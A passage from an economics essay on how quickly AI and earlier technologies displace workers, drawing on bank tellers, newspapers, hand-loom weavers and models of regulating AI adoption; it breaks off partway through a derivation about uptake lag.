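In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) attribute much of the delay to work that official statistics don't count as investment. A firm that installs computers also has to redesign its procedures, train its staff and adapt its software. These changes are valuable, but the firm's accounts mostly show their cost.

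Economists usually calculate productivity growth as a remainder:

*a* = *y* − *αk* − *βn*

Here *y* is the growth of output, *k* and *n* are the growth of capital and labour, and *α* and *β* are their shares of output. The term *a* is the output growth left after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour, and it counts as productivity growth.

Suppose a firm's 100 staff make 100 units a year, and the firm assigns five of them to redesign how it works. Output falls to 95 units with the same number of staff, so measured productivity drops by 5%, even though the five are building something useful. When they finish and return to production, the firm makes 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 16%, although output is only 10% higher than before the redesign. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

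Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate how much investment the statistics miss. If investors value firms at more than their recorded assets, and the excess rises with a particular kind of spending, the researchers count part of the excess as hidden investment. They estimate that American productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, mainly because of software, with the gap widening by about 0.3 percentage points a year. The method may overestimate hidden investment, since investors also pay more for firms that face little competition, and some of those firms own a lot of software.

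If this account is right, some of the growth that statisticians record during a surge happened in earlier years, and the economy changes less abruptly than the figures suggest. But productivity figures would also give poor warning, because they look worst when firms are investing most heavily in reorganising. A government that waited for them to improve before preparing would start late.

### Routine jobs disappeared mainly in recessions

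Computers can do many routine tasks, such as filing and bookkeeping. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu compared changes in routine and other American employment with the dates of recessions, and found that roughly nine-tenths of the job losses in routine occupations since the mid-1980s came within a year of a recession. This called into question economists' long-held assumption that computers gradually replaced the people who did routine tasks. The lost jobs did not return when output recovered. Total employment used to grow by a little over 5% in the two years after a recession ended, but since 1990 it has grown by just under 1%.

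A recession can bring these changes forward because a firm that stops to retrain its staff or replace its systems loses fewer sales when orders are scarce. Its managers are also looking for savings. Some of the least productive firms close, leaving their customers to firms that already use newer methods.

Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, looked for direct evidence in nearly 100 million online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015. They compared 381 American metropolitan areas by how hard the 2008 recession hit them. To exclude local peculiarities, they predicted each area's job losses from its mix of industries before the recession and how those industries fared nationally. They then compared an area whose predicted losses were greater than those in 90% of areas with one near the bottom of the range.

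Advertisements in the hard-hit area became about 5 percentage points more likely to list education or experience requirements, and 2 to 3 points more likely to list computer skills or cognitive skills such as problem-solving. Most of the difference remained at the end of 2015, when unemployment in the two kinds of area had converged. A temporary rise would have shown little, because employers can be choosier when many people are looking for work. The firms that raised their requirements early were the ones that kept them high, and they also tended to buy more computers and other equipment.

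The effects varied by type of routine work. In hard-hit areas, layoffs of factory workers and machine operators rose sharply, and their employment stayed low. Most clerical, administrative and sales jobs survived and paid somewhat better, but employers wanted different people to do them. A clerk who lost a job in 2009 could therefore be unqualified for the many clerk jobs available a few years later.

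These results show that the recession changed the timing, but not how much of the overall change it caused. The share of advertisements with an education requirement rose 23 points in the average area, from 34% to 57%, which is much more than the 5-point difference between areas. Some of the overall rise may come from changes in which employers advertised online. The data also start in 2007, so they can't show directly whether requirements were already rising faster in the areas that later suffered most.

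A burst of this kind can overwhelm an economy that could easily have handled the same losses at an even pace. Suppose computers eliminate two million routine jobs over ten years, and 300,000 of the displaced workers can find new work each year. If 200,000 jobs disappear each year, nobody waits for work. But if 1.8 million of the two million disappear during a recession in years four and five, 1.2 million people are waiting by the end of year five, and the queue doesn't clear until the middle of year ten. The true queue would probably be longer, because employers hire less in a recession. Davis and von Wachter found that people who lose their jobs in a recession also lose more pay, for longer.

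### The pattern looks different outside the United States

Other rich countries also lost middle-skill jobs to technology, so if technology explained the slow return of jobs in America, jobs should have returned slowly in those countries too. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, tested this by comparing recoveries before and after 1985, using data on 28 industries and 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011.

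Across the 17 countries, output recovered more slowly after 1985, but hours worked did not recover significantly more slowly, and industries with a lot of routine work did not fall behind the others. The United States was an exception. In an American industry with a routine score one standard deviation above average, growth in hours during the first year of recovery worsened by about 2 percentage points more than in an average industry. Across all 17 countries, the difference was about 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

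Graetz and Michaels suggest that American firms may adopt technology differently, or that American policies and institutions may be responsible. Other economists point to longer unemployment benefits during recessions and to the decline of unions, which may have made it easier for employers to replace staff when business was bad. If institutions are the reason, a government has some control over whether slow technological change causes sudden job losses.

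However, this study mainly tests what happens after recessions, and a burst of losses can occur during one even if employment then recovers normally. In the full sample, industries with more routine work lost more hours in recessions, both before and after 1985. Graetz and Michaels also found some signs that recessions had become worse for middle-skill workers. Edin and colleagues found that in Sweden, the earnings gap for people who had started in shrinking occupations widened during downturns. Recessions therefore seem likely to concentrate losses in many countries, but the long wait for jobs to return looks mostly American.

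### Bank tellers and the cash machine

Cash machines took over one of a bank teller's main tasks, yet the number of tellers in the United States rose for decades after the machines first appeared at the end of the 1960s. According to Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015), the number of cash machines grew from 60,000 to 352,000 between 1985 and 2002, while the number of tellers grew from 500,000 to 527,000. By 2006 there were about 608,000 tellers.

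The economist James Bessen attributes this to the machines making branches cheaper to run, which led banks to open more of them. The average urban branch needed about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, but the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Together these two changes would have cut the number of urban tellers by only about 7%. Tellers also handled less cash and spent more time selling loans and other services to customers they knew.

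Banks also opened new branches because many states relaxed their limits on branches in the 1980s and 1990s, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). Teller jobs therefore survived partly because of a legal change that had little to do with cash machines and that banks could benefit from only once.

The number of bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and then fell by roughly 20,000, at an accelerating pace, according to the Richmond Fed (2025). Customers could now deposit a cheque by photographing it with a phone. Oks (2026) contrasts the phone with the cash machine in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*. The cash machine did part of a teller's job but left people with reasons to visit a branch, while the phone removed many of those reasons.

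Phones probably explain only part of the decline. *The Decline of Bank Branching*, which covers 2001 to 2023, finds that branches declined mainly because deposits from customers who move their money when interest rates change became less valuable to banks. These customers also use digital banking more. The pandemic, which moved office work into people's homes, also sped up branch closures. Most customers lost little. Adams (2025) found that the number of branches fell by 19% between 2014 and 2024, but the average distance to the nearest one rose by less than a third of a mile.

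Forecasters knew about online banking but failed to predict the loss of bank teller jobs. In 2012 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics warned that online and mobile banking would reduce demand for tellers, but it projected that their number would rise slightly, from 560,000 in 2010 to 567,300 in 2020. By 2025 the number had fallen to 339,200, according to the Bureau's *Tellers*, which now projects a further fall of 13% by 2035.

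Although this decline was a sharp change of direction, the number of tellers fell by only about 3% a year after 2010. Many tellers leave the job every year anyway, so banks can make most of the cuts by not replacing them. The bureau's current projections imply that about 31,000 tellers will leave the occupation each year, while the number of jobs will fall by only about 4,500 a year.

The loss then falls largely on people who would have become tellers. Kiernan reports in *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* that job postings for tellers have fallen by almost two-thirds since 2010. Banks now advertise for "universal bankers" and expect them to know about loans and sell products. About 83% of tellers have no bachelor's degree, and only 4% move up to better-paid roles such as loan officer. Advertised pay for universal bankers has also dropped, from nearly $70,000 when the role appeared in the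 early 2010s to about $52,000.

People still cite bank tellers as a reason not to worry about automation. Tellers are good evidence that automating a task need not eliminate a job. But the data on tellers were still reassuring in 2006, after more than thirty years, so a job's survival through one technology is poor evidence that it will survive the next.

### Newspapers and online advertising

American newspapers had about ten years of the commercial internet before it destroyed most of their advertising business. Their revenue seemed stable for most of that time, according to figures from the Newspaper Association of America, the industry's trade body.

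| Year | Total advertising revenue | Print classified advertising |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $48.7 billion | $19.6 billion |
| 2005 | $49.4 billion | $17.3 billion |
| 2007 | $45.4 billion | $14.2 billion |
| 2009 | $27.6 billion | $6.2 billion |
| 2010 | $25.8 billion | $5.6 billion |

Newspapers' advertising revenue was slightly higher in 2005 than in 2000, then fell by 44% over the next four years. About half of the loss was in classified advertising, the short notices for jobs, cars and homes. The totals are not adjusted for inflation, and they include advertising on newspapers' own websites except in 2000, when the association counted only print.

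Total revenue was stable between 2000 and 2005, but prices rose by about 13%, so revenue had already fallen by around a tenth in real terms. Help-wanted advertising dropped from about $8.7 billion to $5.1 billion over the same years, as employers moved to websites. Property advertisements from a housing boom made up for part of the loss, but publishers lost those too when the boom ended.

Many publishers had seen the threat early. Knight Ridder, one of the largest newspaper companies, launched a home information service called Viewtron in 1983 and closed it in 1986 after losing about $50 million. In 1995 nine newspaper companies formed the New Century Network to put their papers online together, but they disagreed about what it should do and shut it down in 1998. Knight Ridder and another publisher, Tribune, bought the jobs website CareerBuilder in 2000. *The Wall Street Journal* was charging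 online readers by 1997. *The New York Times* began charging for its columnists online in 2005, stopped in 2007, and introduced a broader subscription in 2011.

These efforts failed to replace the lost revenue because newspapers had little to sell online that was as scarce as print advertising space. In many cities, one newspaper had been the only practical way to reach most households, so it could charge advertisers high prices. Online, it competed with every other website and with Google, which could show ads to people already searching for a product. Between 2005 and 2009, newspapers' annual print advertising revenue fell by $22.6 billion, while their online advertising revenue rose by $0.7 billion.

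Classified advertising was even harder to defend. Craigslist, which began as an email list in San Francisco in 1995 and spread to other cities from 2000, let people post most notices for free. A publisher could match that price only by giving up its own classified revenue straight away. Waiting a few more years was often more profitable, even if the publisher knew the revenue would eventually disappear.

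Other publishers misjudged how much time they had, and the quiet years hurt them by encouraging them to borrow. In 2006 McClatchy, a newspaper chain, borrowed heavily to buy Knight Ridder for about $4.5 billion, just before advertising revenue collapsed. Tribune also went deeply into debt in a 2007 buyout and filed for bankruptcy at the end of 2008.

Newspaper staff bore much of the loss. The Pew Research Center estimates that employment in American newspaper newsrooms fell from about 71,000 in 2008 to about 31,000 in 2020. Advertisers saved money, since people who had paid to advertise a used car could now do it for free, but the savings did not go to the reporters whose salaries the advertisements had covered.

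The argument that slow uptake gives people time to adapt assumes that those who see a change coming can do something about it. The workers in Lehr and Restrepo's model use advance warning to save and to move into other work. In principle, a newspaper reporter could have done the same. But a newspaper company had no equally profitable business to move into, so an earlier warning would mainly have given its owners a reason to sell sooner.

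### What sets off a burst

A recession makes many firms reorganise at the same time, but it seldom creates the reason to do so. For example, newspapers' print advertising revenue fell by about 9% in the 2001 recession and recovered over the next few years. After the much deeper recession of 2008 and 2009, it kept falling even as the economy grew, because advertisers who had stopped buying space could now advertise more cheaply elsewhere. A recession is therefore most dangerous to an occupation or industry when a good substitute already exists but habit or long contracts have kept customers from switching.

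Networks can produce sudden losses without a recession. Suppose an advertisement in the local paper costs $40, a website is free, and someone selling a car would pay up to $100 to reach every buyer in town. The seller will use the website as well as the paper as soon as it has any visitors, but will keep paying for the paper while more than 40% of buyers look only there. The website's audience can therefore grow from nothing to 60% of buyers before the paper loses this seller. If all sellers are alike, they all stop paying soon afterwards. Real sellers differ, which spreads out the losses, but each one who leaves gives buyers less reason to read the paper, which speeds the losses up again. Before sellers start to leave, the danger is visible in the website's audience but not in the paper's revenue.

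A competitor with a new business model can damage established firms even if they have adopted the technology themselves. By 2005 nearly every American newspaper had a website, so the industry's uptake of the internet was well advanced. Its revenue collapsed because other companies used the internet to offer advertisers something cheaper or better. Amodei predicts that startups will displace companies that are slow to use AI in the same way. Slow uptake within an industry therefore protects its workers only while new firms can't easily enter. A hospital or a bank has more protection than a newspaper had, because a newcomer needs licences, capital and the public's trust.

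These causes can also reinforce each other, as they did for newspapers. Craigslist and Google built their audiences during years of economic growth, and the recession then gave advertisers a reason to reconsider what they were paying for.

### When a calm average is misleading

Low average job losses are reassuring only if the average covers the conditions in which losses usually occur. American data from a period of economic growth would have missed most of the decline in routine jobs. Similarly, low job losses from AI while the economy is growing are weak evidence about what employers will do in the next recession, especially in the United States.

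Totals can also hide early declines. Newspapers' help-wanted revenue was falling by 2005 while their total revenue held up, and a bank can stop recruiting tellers well before teller numbers fall much. Vacancies and the fastest-shrinking source of income are therefore likely to give earlier warning than total employment or revenue. But they are also noisier, so a government that acted on every drop in vacancies would often prepare for declines that didn't happen.

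Change that is slow on average still helps some workers. Tellers who wanted to stay in banking had decades to learn to sell loans, and many clerical jobs survived the 2008 recession in a changed form. But Levy Yeyati's slow path depends on firms automating at different times, and a recession or a new competitor can make many of them automate at once.

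## When slow uptake hides the need to adapt

British hand-loom weavers had far longer to adapt than American newspapers did. More than thirty years passed between the invention of the power loom and its spread through their trade, and their number more than doubled in that time. The third premise is that people notice what is coming and use the time that slow uptake gives them. Weavers noticed that something was wrong, but for most of those years neither they nor Parliament could tell that a machine would end the trade.

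### The rise and fall of hand-loom weaving

Hand-loom weaving became a good trade because machines had taken over spinning. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 hours by about 1795. Cheap yarn created far more weaving than the existing weavers could do. Newcomers could learn the work quickly and do it at home on an inexpensive loom. *The Industrial Revolution*, a history of the period, describes farmers having to raise wages to keep their labourers. A witness in Chapman's *Lancashire Cotton Industry* (1904) remembered the muslin weavers of about 1793 delivering their cloth in top boots and ruffled shirts.

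The clergyman Edmund Cartwright had invented a power loom by 1787, before most of this boom. At first, workers had to stop the machine often to treat the threads, and it kept running when a thread broke. Two inventors largely removed the need for these stops in 1803 and 1804, but in 1819 the cotton manufacturer John Kennedy still doubted whether the labour the loom saved was worth the expense. In the first decade of the nineteenth century, a power loom was hardly faster than a hand loom. By the mid-1820s it had an advantage of about seven and a half to one.

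| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Power looms | A hand-loom weaver's weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1801 | 164,000 | Very few | 26s 8d |
| 1806 | 184,000 | Very few | 20s |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 2,400 | 14s 7d |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 8s 9d |
| About 1830 | 240,000 | 55,500 | 6s 4d |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 100,000 | 5s 6d |

Pay is in shillings and pence, with twelve pence to the shilling, and each figure is an average for the surrounding years. Around 1800 a weaver's weekly pay bought about 281 pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, but by 1830 it bought 83 pounds. The number of weavers held steady through the 1820s and then fell quickly, to 135,000 in 1839, 40,000 in 1850 and 3,000 in 1862.

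These figures are rough. Weavers were paid by the piece, so incomes varied, and much of the evidence comes from inquiries that weavers had petitioned for, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. The table shows the pay of a large part of the trade, but not of the most skilled weavers, who still earned 20 to 28 shillings a week around 1839. But weekly pay understates the decline, because weavers had reportedly worked four days a week in the good years and were working six days of 14 to 16 hours by the 1830s. The historian Duncan Bythell, whom Acemoglu and Johnson cite, thinks the early counts are unreliable but accepts a peak of 200,000 to 250,000 weavers.

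### Why people kept entering the trade

In 1806 a hand-loom weaver earned about twice as much as a worker in a cotton factory, and weavers continued to earn more until about 1815. If their pay fell in a straight line from 20 shillings in 1806 to about 8 in 1820, someone who took up weaving in 1806 earned nearly 40% more over those fourteen years than a factory worker. So even a young man who could predict these wages perfectly might have become a weaver, but he would then have had trouble leaving the trade.

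Acemoglu and Johnson draw on *The Handloom Weavers*, Bythell's detailed study of the Lancashire trade, to explain why so few weavers left it. Until factories expanded in the 1820s, Lancashire had little other work to offer. Machines had already taken over much of spinning, and returning to farming was hard. The factories that installed power looms hired mostly women and children to run them. Some weavers could not spare the few days needed to learn another kind of weaving, or the 20 shillings to refit a loom. Many also disliked factory discipline, which some historians consider more important than the lack of jobs.

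Younger people did eventually leave weaving. *The Industrial Revolution* records that an official who investigated the trade in 1840 found young men earning more or abandoning it, while older weavers had "lived on in hope of better times". But weaving was so easy to learn that it also attracted people with few other choices, and in the west of Scotland Irish immigrants competed for the work.

Low pay also slowed the spread of the power loom. Hand weavers made some kinds of cloth so cheaply that machinery was not worth buying. Someone counting power looms in those trades might have concluded that the weavers were safe, even though employers had held off buying machines because the weavers were paid so little. The same could happen with AI. If office workers' pay falls, their employers will have less reason to automate the work, and slow uptake will then be partly a result of harm to those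 workers.

### A warning with more than one cause

Weavers told Parliament that their pay was falling. In 1811 a House of Commons committee rejected petitions from Manchester, Bolton and Scotland in *On Petition of Several Weavers*. It refused to regulate the trade, partly because, it said, the same arguments would once have kept out the hand loom. It also refused to give money to people "suffering under temporary distress", and blamed the distress on falling sales of cotton goods.

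The committee's diagnosis was reasonable at the time. Two years later the country had only 2,400 power looms, and *The Industrial Revolution* argues that machinery can't explain the weavers' distress in this period. Even in 1820, power looms did only about 15% of the weaving, assuming each did the work of three hand looms. Acemoglu and Johnson link the fall in pay to the power loom, but the timing suggests that overcrowding and disrupted trade caused most of the early decline. The power loom then prevented a recovery. Parliament could see wages falling for twenty years, but for roughly the first ten the power loom was not the main cause.

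Earlier experience with machines was also misleading. Workers had rioted against spinning machines in 1779, but weaving then seemed to absorb the people who lost their work, and many economists concluded that new machinery would always be this painless. In 1817 John Barton wrote to David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, arguing that machines could reduce the demand for labour. Ricardo rejected the argument, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce that demand. He changed his mind in print in 1821. By then the power loom was 34 years old and the number of hand-loom weavers had reached its peak.

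The mechanization of spinning had also caused hardship. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* uses more than 2,200 observations by people of the time to trace what happened to hand spinners, most of them women. It finds unemployment among them from the 1780s until at least the mid-1830s. Economists had drawn their reassuring lesson from the demand for weavers without counting the spinners who lost their work.

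### Engels' pause

Wages stagnated across much of the British economy in these decades. The economic historian Robert Allen calls this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Output per worker rose, but real wages (what workers could buy with their pay) began to keep up only after the middle of the century, as Kishtainy (2025) explains in *A New Industrial Revolution?*

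Historians disagree about how complete the pause was. Between 1815 and 1851, real wages rose by 21% according to Charles Feinstein, 25% according to Allen and 51% according to Gregory Clark. Their estimates of money wages are very similar, so the disagreement is about prices. Bread and flour made up 18.5% of a working family's spending in Clark's first price index and about 30% in Feinstein's. Allen objected that Clark had relied partly on a political pamphlet from 1734. Clark later raised the share, but the two sides still disagree about the price of bread itself. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's index, but find that weavers' real pay collapsed whichever index they use. All of these series measure wages, so they leave out people who had none, such as the unemployed spinners.

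The cause of the pause is uncertain too. War, bad harvests and rapid population growth all held down living standards in the same years, and machinery had transformed only a few industries, so the pause can't all be attributed to automation. But it helps explain why weavers had no better work to move to. The pause also shows how hard it is to detect slow harm. After two centuries of research, economists' estimates of how much wages rose still differ by a factor of two. A minister in 1820 had no reliable wage statistics. Modern governments have far better ones, but they would still struggle to separate a slow effect of AI from everything else that affects wages.

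### Why current pay gives little warning

Employers pay what it takes to hire someone this year, so they have no reason to pay less now for a job that a machine will do in fifteen years. Pay may even rise if young people foresee an occupation's decline and avoid it, because the remaining workers become scarce and can ask for more. A high wage can therefore mean either that an occupation is healthy or that young people expect it to decline.

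Share prices should reflect a future decline sooner, because an investor who expects profits to fall in fifteen years will pay less for the company today. But nobody trades shares in careers, so a student choosing between accounting and nursing has no such price to consult. Investors also make mistakes, as McClatchy did when it bought Knight Ridder.

### Why politics waits for a crisis

In *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers* (1827), Parliament's Select Committee on Emigration described the change from hand looms to power looms as "in gradual but certain progress". It noted that growth in the cotton trade had until recently absorbed nearly everyone the machines displaced. Then a downturn hit weavers who were already competing with machines, and most other kinds of work had no openings.

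The committee wrote this when parts of Lancashire and Scotland were close to famine, and its main proposal was small. It thought the government and charities could settle about 1,200 families, or six to seven thousand people, in North America for £75,000. Even if all of them had been weavers, that would have been less than 3% of the trade. In the 1830s an employer named John Fielden wanted a minimum wage for weavers, but Parliament never enacted one.

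The political scientist Jacob Hacker uses the term "policy drift" for one way governments fail to respond to slow change. Old rules stay in place while circumstances change, so the rules' effects change without a vote. For example, the US Congress left the federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour from 2009 to 2024, while prices rose by nearly half, so the wage lost almost a third of its buying power. People who wanted a lower minimum wage could get one by blocking an increase, without having to win a vote for a cut.

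English poor relief drifted in a similar way. Each parish supported its own poor with a local tax, which worked tolerably when only a few families needed help. But weavers lived close together, so when their trade declined, the cost fell on parishes full of weavers. The 1827 committee found that poorer taxpayers in these places had begun to need relief themselves. The law had stayed the same, but the tax was now making more people poor. If AI shifts income from wages to profits, a welfare system that depends on payroll taxes could develop a similar problem, with less money coming in as more people need help.

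Drift is harder to defend in a crisis because many people suffer at once and voters can see it, as they could when the US Congress created unemployment insurance in 1935. Slow change sometimes gets a response too, when someone with influence pays for the damage as it happens, as insurers did with electrical fires. The weavers had no such influence. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and the authorities jailed strikers when 10,000 weavers went on strike in 1813. Parliament failed to act partly because it was indifferent to people without power, which makes its inaction a weaker guide to what modern democracies would do.

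### When waiting is informative

Adaptation depends both on whether people act on what they see and on how much they learn while they wait. Economists disagree about the second in the case of AI.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a new technology that makes the economy grow faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries will be unable to stop using it. Let *μ* be the chance, as far as anyone can tell, that a disaster is coming. Each year without one makes people more confident:

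d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*)

The constant *λ* is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if one were coming. In the paper's example, *μ* starts at 20% and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, so *λ* is 0.05. The chance that one is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40.

An industry should switch to the new technology once the extra output is worth more than the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. Industries where misuse would do little damage should therefore switch first, and the most dangerous ones should wait until *μ* is low. In the example, half of the industries using the technology could not switch back, and a disaster would do damage worth between one and five times an industry's output. The best path then reaches full adoption in about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and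 in almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8% a year.

In the model, faster progress in a technology can justify slower adoption. The damage a technology can do is proportional to its capabilities, so faster progress would make a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years' delay matters less in comparison. If the possible damage is small, however, faster progress justifies faster adoption.

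The case for going slowly assumes that a disaster arrives at the same rate however many industries use the technology. In the model, a society that uses none of it therefore learns as quickly as one that uses it everywhere. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many kinds of misuse before use is widespread. They also accept that early use might teach people something, which could justify experiments.

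Acemoglu and Lensman want the least harmful uses of AI to be adopted first, but even when uptake is slow, firms start with the uses that are easiest and most profitable for them. Uptake could therefore happen at the right average pace but in the wrong order. Their example is disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A hospital, meanwhile, may take years to approve a harmless scheduling tool.

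### When only use is informative

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that people discover harm only by using AI. There are two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the share of possible uses that people have adopted, *x*. If they find no harm, their estimate of the chance that AI is harmful falls from *μ* to

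*μ*(1 − *x*) / [*μ*(1 − *x*) + 1 − *μ*]

Suppose *μ* is 30%. If people adopt half of the possible uses and nothing goes wrong, *μ* falls to about 18%. If they adopt only a tenth and nothing goes wrong, it falls to about 28%, so with slower adoption they learn almost nothing from the absence of problems.

This can make it worth using AI even when the expected damage at first exceeds the benefit. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period but does damage of 4 if AI is harmful. If people couldn't learn, they should use it only when the chance of harm is below 25%. But if one period of full use reveals whether AI is harmful and they can then stop, they should try it whenever the chance is below 40%, ignoring any discount for the future. At exactly 40%, they expect to lose 0.6 in the first period, but they have a 60% chance of finding that AI is safe and gaining 1 in the second, an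 expected gain of 0.6 that offsets the loss.

The argument weakens if people can't stop. Gans compares how fast a society should adopt AI at first with how fast it should do so if it had no way of learning:

| How people learn | They can reverse adoption | They cannot reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower if AI looks worthwhile on balance, but sometimes faster if it does not |
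| In a laboratory | No difference | Slower if AI looks worthwhile on balance, otherwise no difference |

Gans thinks laboratory testing suits products that behave the same way after release, such as drugs and building materials. It also suits some dangerous AI capabilities, since a developer can check before release whether a model can write malicious software. Harms that depend on how people react are harder to test for. Testing a chatbot in a laboratory can't show a school whether pupils will stop trying, or whether they will gain more from personal tuition than they lose. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, lists misinformation and the replacement of workers as other harms that are hard to assess without real use.

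Acemoglu and Lensman list misinformation and mass unemployment among the harms their model covers. They and Gans therefore disagree about what people can find out in advance, and on unemployment the history of the weavers supports Gans. Very few people used power looms between 1787 and 1813, and in those 26 years almost nobody learned what would happen to hand-loom weavers.

But his case for faster use is strongest when that use is reversible, and job losses are hard to reverse. A firm can cancel its AI subscription, but by then its former staff may have retired or moved away, and it may have stopped training juniors. Job loss therefore belongs in the upper right of the table, where the best policy is often partial use, enough to reveal the harm but not enough to commit everyone.

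Both models also assume that a government acts on what it learns. If it would do nothing, as Parliament mostly did after 1827, the information has no value and the argument for either speed disappears. Gans finds that when people learn by using AI and can reverse its adoption, spending in advance to reduce the damage makes learning less valuable, because mistakes do less harm. Better support for people who lose their jobs would help even if nobody could predict which jobs will go.

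### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to steer when it is new, which is also when people know least about what it will do. By the time they know, firms have invested in it, workers have trained for it and laws have been written around it, so changing course is expensive. In 1813 Parliament could have taxed or licensed 2,400 power looms without much trouble, but it had little reason to. By the time it had a reason, in 1833, there were 100,000 looms, and the factory owners had just gained the vote.

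Slow uptake keeps a technology easy to steer for longer, which is valuable if people learn about it from research or simply as time passes. If they learn only by using it, slow uptake also keeps them ignorant for longer. Delay helps to the extent that people's knowledge of the technology grows faster than their commitment to it.

Developers can also commit themselves to one kind of AI while most of the economy is hardly using the technology. Gans cites research on nuclear power, where military needs influenced the choice of reactor and the industry then struggled to switch to designs that might have been safer or more efficient. He worries that AI developers may similarly concentrate on a few designs, and he suggests that governments fund alternatives before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

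### Warning without mass use

One reply to the dilemma is that people don't need mass use to learn. They can forecast, run trials and watch the first users.

Forecasts tend to predict the direction of change better than its timing, as the official forecasts for bank tellers did. Barton's 1817 argument was sound, but a weaver couldn't have used it to decide when to leave the trade. Such forecasts are most useful for decisions that make sense whenever the change comes, such as teaching young people skills they can use in several occupations.

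Trials can be more precise. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments over a pause in development, so that people find harms while they can still limit the damage. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose that a regulator first decide whether a system needs a restricted test, then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. In their model, this works better than a tax on expected harm because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe each developer's beliefs.

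However, a trial mostly reveals direct effects. If one accounting firm tests an AI bookkeeper, its managers can learn how many errors the system makes and how many hours it saves, but not what will happen to bookkeepers' pay when every firm has one. During the trial, a bookkeeper who leaves can still find the same job at another firm. Pay across the occupation changes only when many employers adopt the technology, and trials are supposed to happen before then.

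Early users come closer to showing these wider effects. Power looms were affecting weavers in Oldham by about 1820. In 1834, Bolton still had at least 7,000 hand-loom weavers and only 733 power-loom workers. A young person in Bolton could have seen what was happening to weavers in Oldham and chosen another trade. Other office workers could get a similar warning from what happens to computer programmers, who already use AI for much of their work.

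The first group to change may be unlike later ones, so its experience could mislead people, just as experience with spinning machines misled people about the power loom. Programmers could do well because cheaper software leads customers to order much more of it. That would be weak evidence about payroll clerks, since a firm doesn't need more payslips when they become cheaper to produce.

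## Whether unused capability is released suddenly

The fourth premise is that the economy absorbs unused AI capability gradually. Early users can warn others only if the others follow some years later. If payroll offices, law firms and insurers all caught up with computer programmers within a year or two, the warning would come too late to be much use. Whether the premise holds depends on how much capability is unused and on what could lead many firms to start using it at once.

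### Three meanings of "overhang"

The word "overhang" became common in debates about pausing AI development. Jeffrey Heninger describes the worry in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). If governments banned all progress in AI for five years while computer chips kept improving, developers could train systems with far more computing power than before as soon as the ban ended, and AI might leap ahead. This kind of overhang, called a hardware overhang, concerns how fast the best AI systems improve, and it could occur even in an economy that used every new system on the day it came out.

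The fourth premise concerns capability that firms could use profitably but do not yet use. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* gives a rough idea of its size. It reports that language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative ones, and compares these shares with the tasks for which people use Claude at work. The gap overstates the amount of profitable unused capability, because a task that a model can do in theory may not be worth handing over.

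OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (January 2026) uses "capability overhang" in another sense, to mean the gap between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from it. But the figure that OpenAI publicised measures a gap between users. According to *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a heavy ChatGPT user (at the 95th percentile) uses seven times as much of its "thinking capabilities" as the median user. OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the chunks of text a model produces while working towards an answer, and compared only people on the same $20-a-month plan. Heavy users also used almost three times as many tokens per message, so they differ in what they ask for as well as in how often they ask.

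The sevenfold figure can't measure how much capability is going unused. A heavy user may have more work that suits AI. If OpenAI released a much better model and nobody changed their habits, unused capability would grow while the ratio between users stayed at seven. OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy and thinks it understates the gap, partly because it leaves out people on more expensive plans. The average OpenAI employee uses fifteen times as much as the median subscriber. Perhaps more usefully, 14% of active users on ChatGPT's plan for large companies had never tried its reasoning models, even though their employers were already paying for them. That capability could come into use with very little investment.

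### How a falling lag compresses change

Let *F*(*t*) be what the best AI systems can do in year *t*, and suppose the economy uses what they could do *L* years earlier, so that *L* is the uptake lag. What the economy uses is then

*U*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − *L*)

If the lag *L* is always five years, the economy goes through the same changes as the frontier, at the same speed, five years later. A constant lag therefore delays change without slowing it. If the frontier accelerates, the economy accelerates five years later.

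If the lag itself changes, the pace of change in the economy is

d*U*/d*t* = *F*′(*t* − *L*) × (1 − d*L*/d*t*)

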